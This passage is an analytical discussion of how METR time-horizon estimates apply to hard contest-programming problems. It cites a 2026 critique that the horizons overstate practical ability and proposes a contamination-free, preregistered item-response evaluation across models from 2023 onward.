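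METR's time horizons are even harder to apply to these problems. o4-mini had a horizon of 77 minutes, yet it solved none of the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems. The few humans who solve such problems do so within a contest of a few hours. A contest problem can be short but depend on an idea most people never find, whereas METR's longer tasks often require many ordinary steps, such as repeatedly debugging a complex system. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across types of work.

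Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for predicting the automation of research, but it matters less for contest programming because, like the benchmarks, contest problems are exactly stated and automatically graded.

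A direct test would fit an item response model to contest problems alone. Whenever a contest publishes new problems, the evaluator would run every model from 2023 onwards that is still available on them, with the same harness and number of attempts. No model would have seen the problems in training, and the older models' results would put the contests on a common scale. Before running each new model, the evaluator would register the range that the earlier trend predicts for it.
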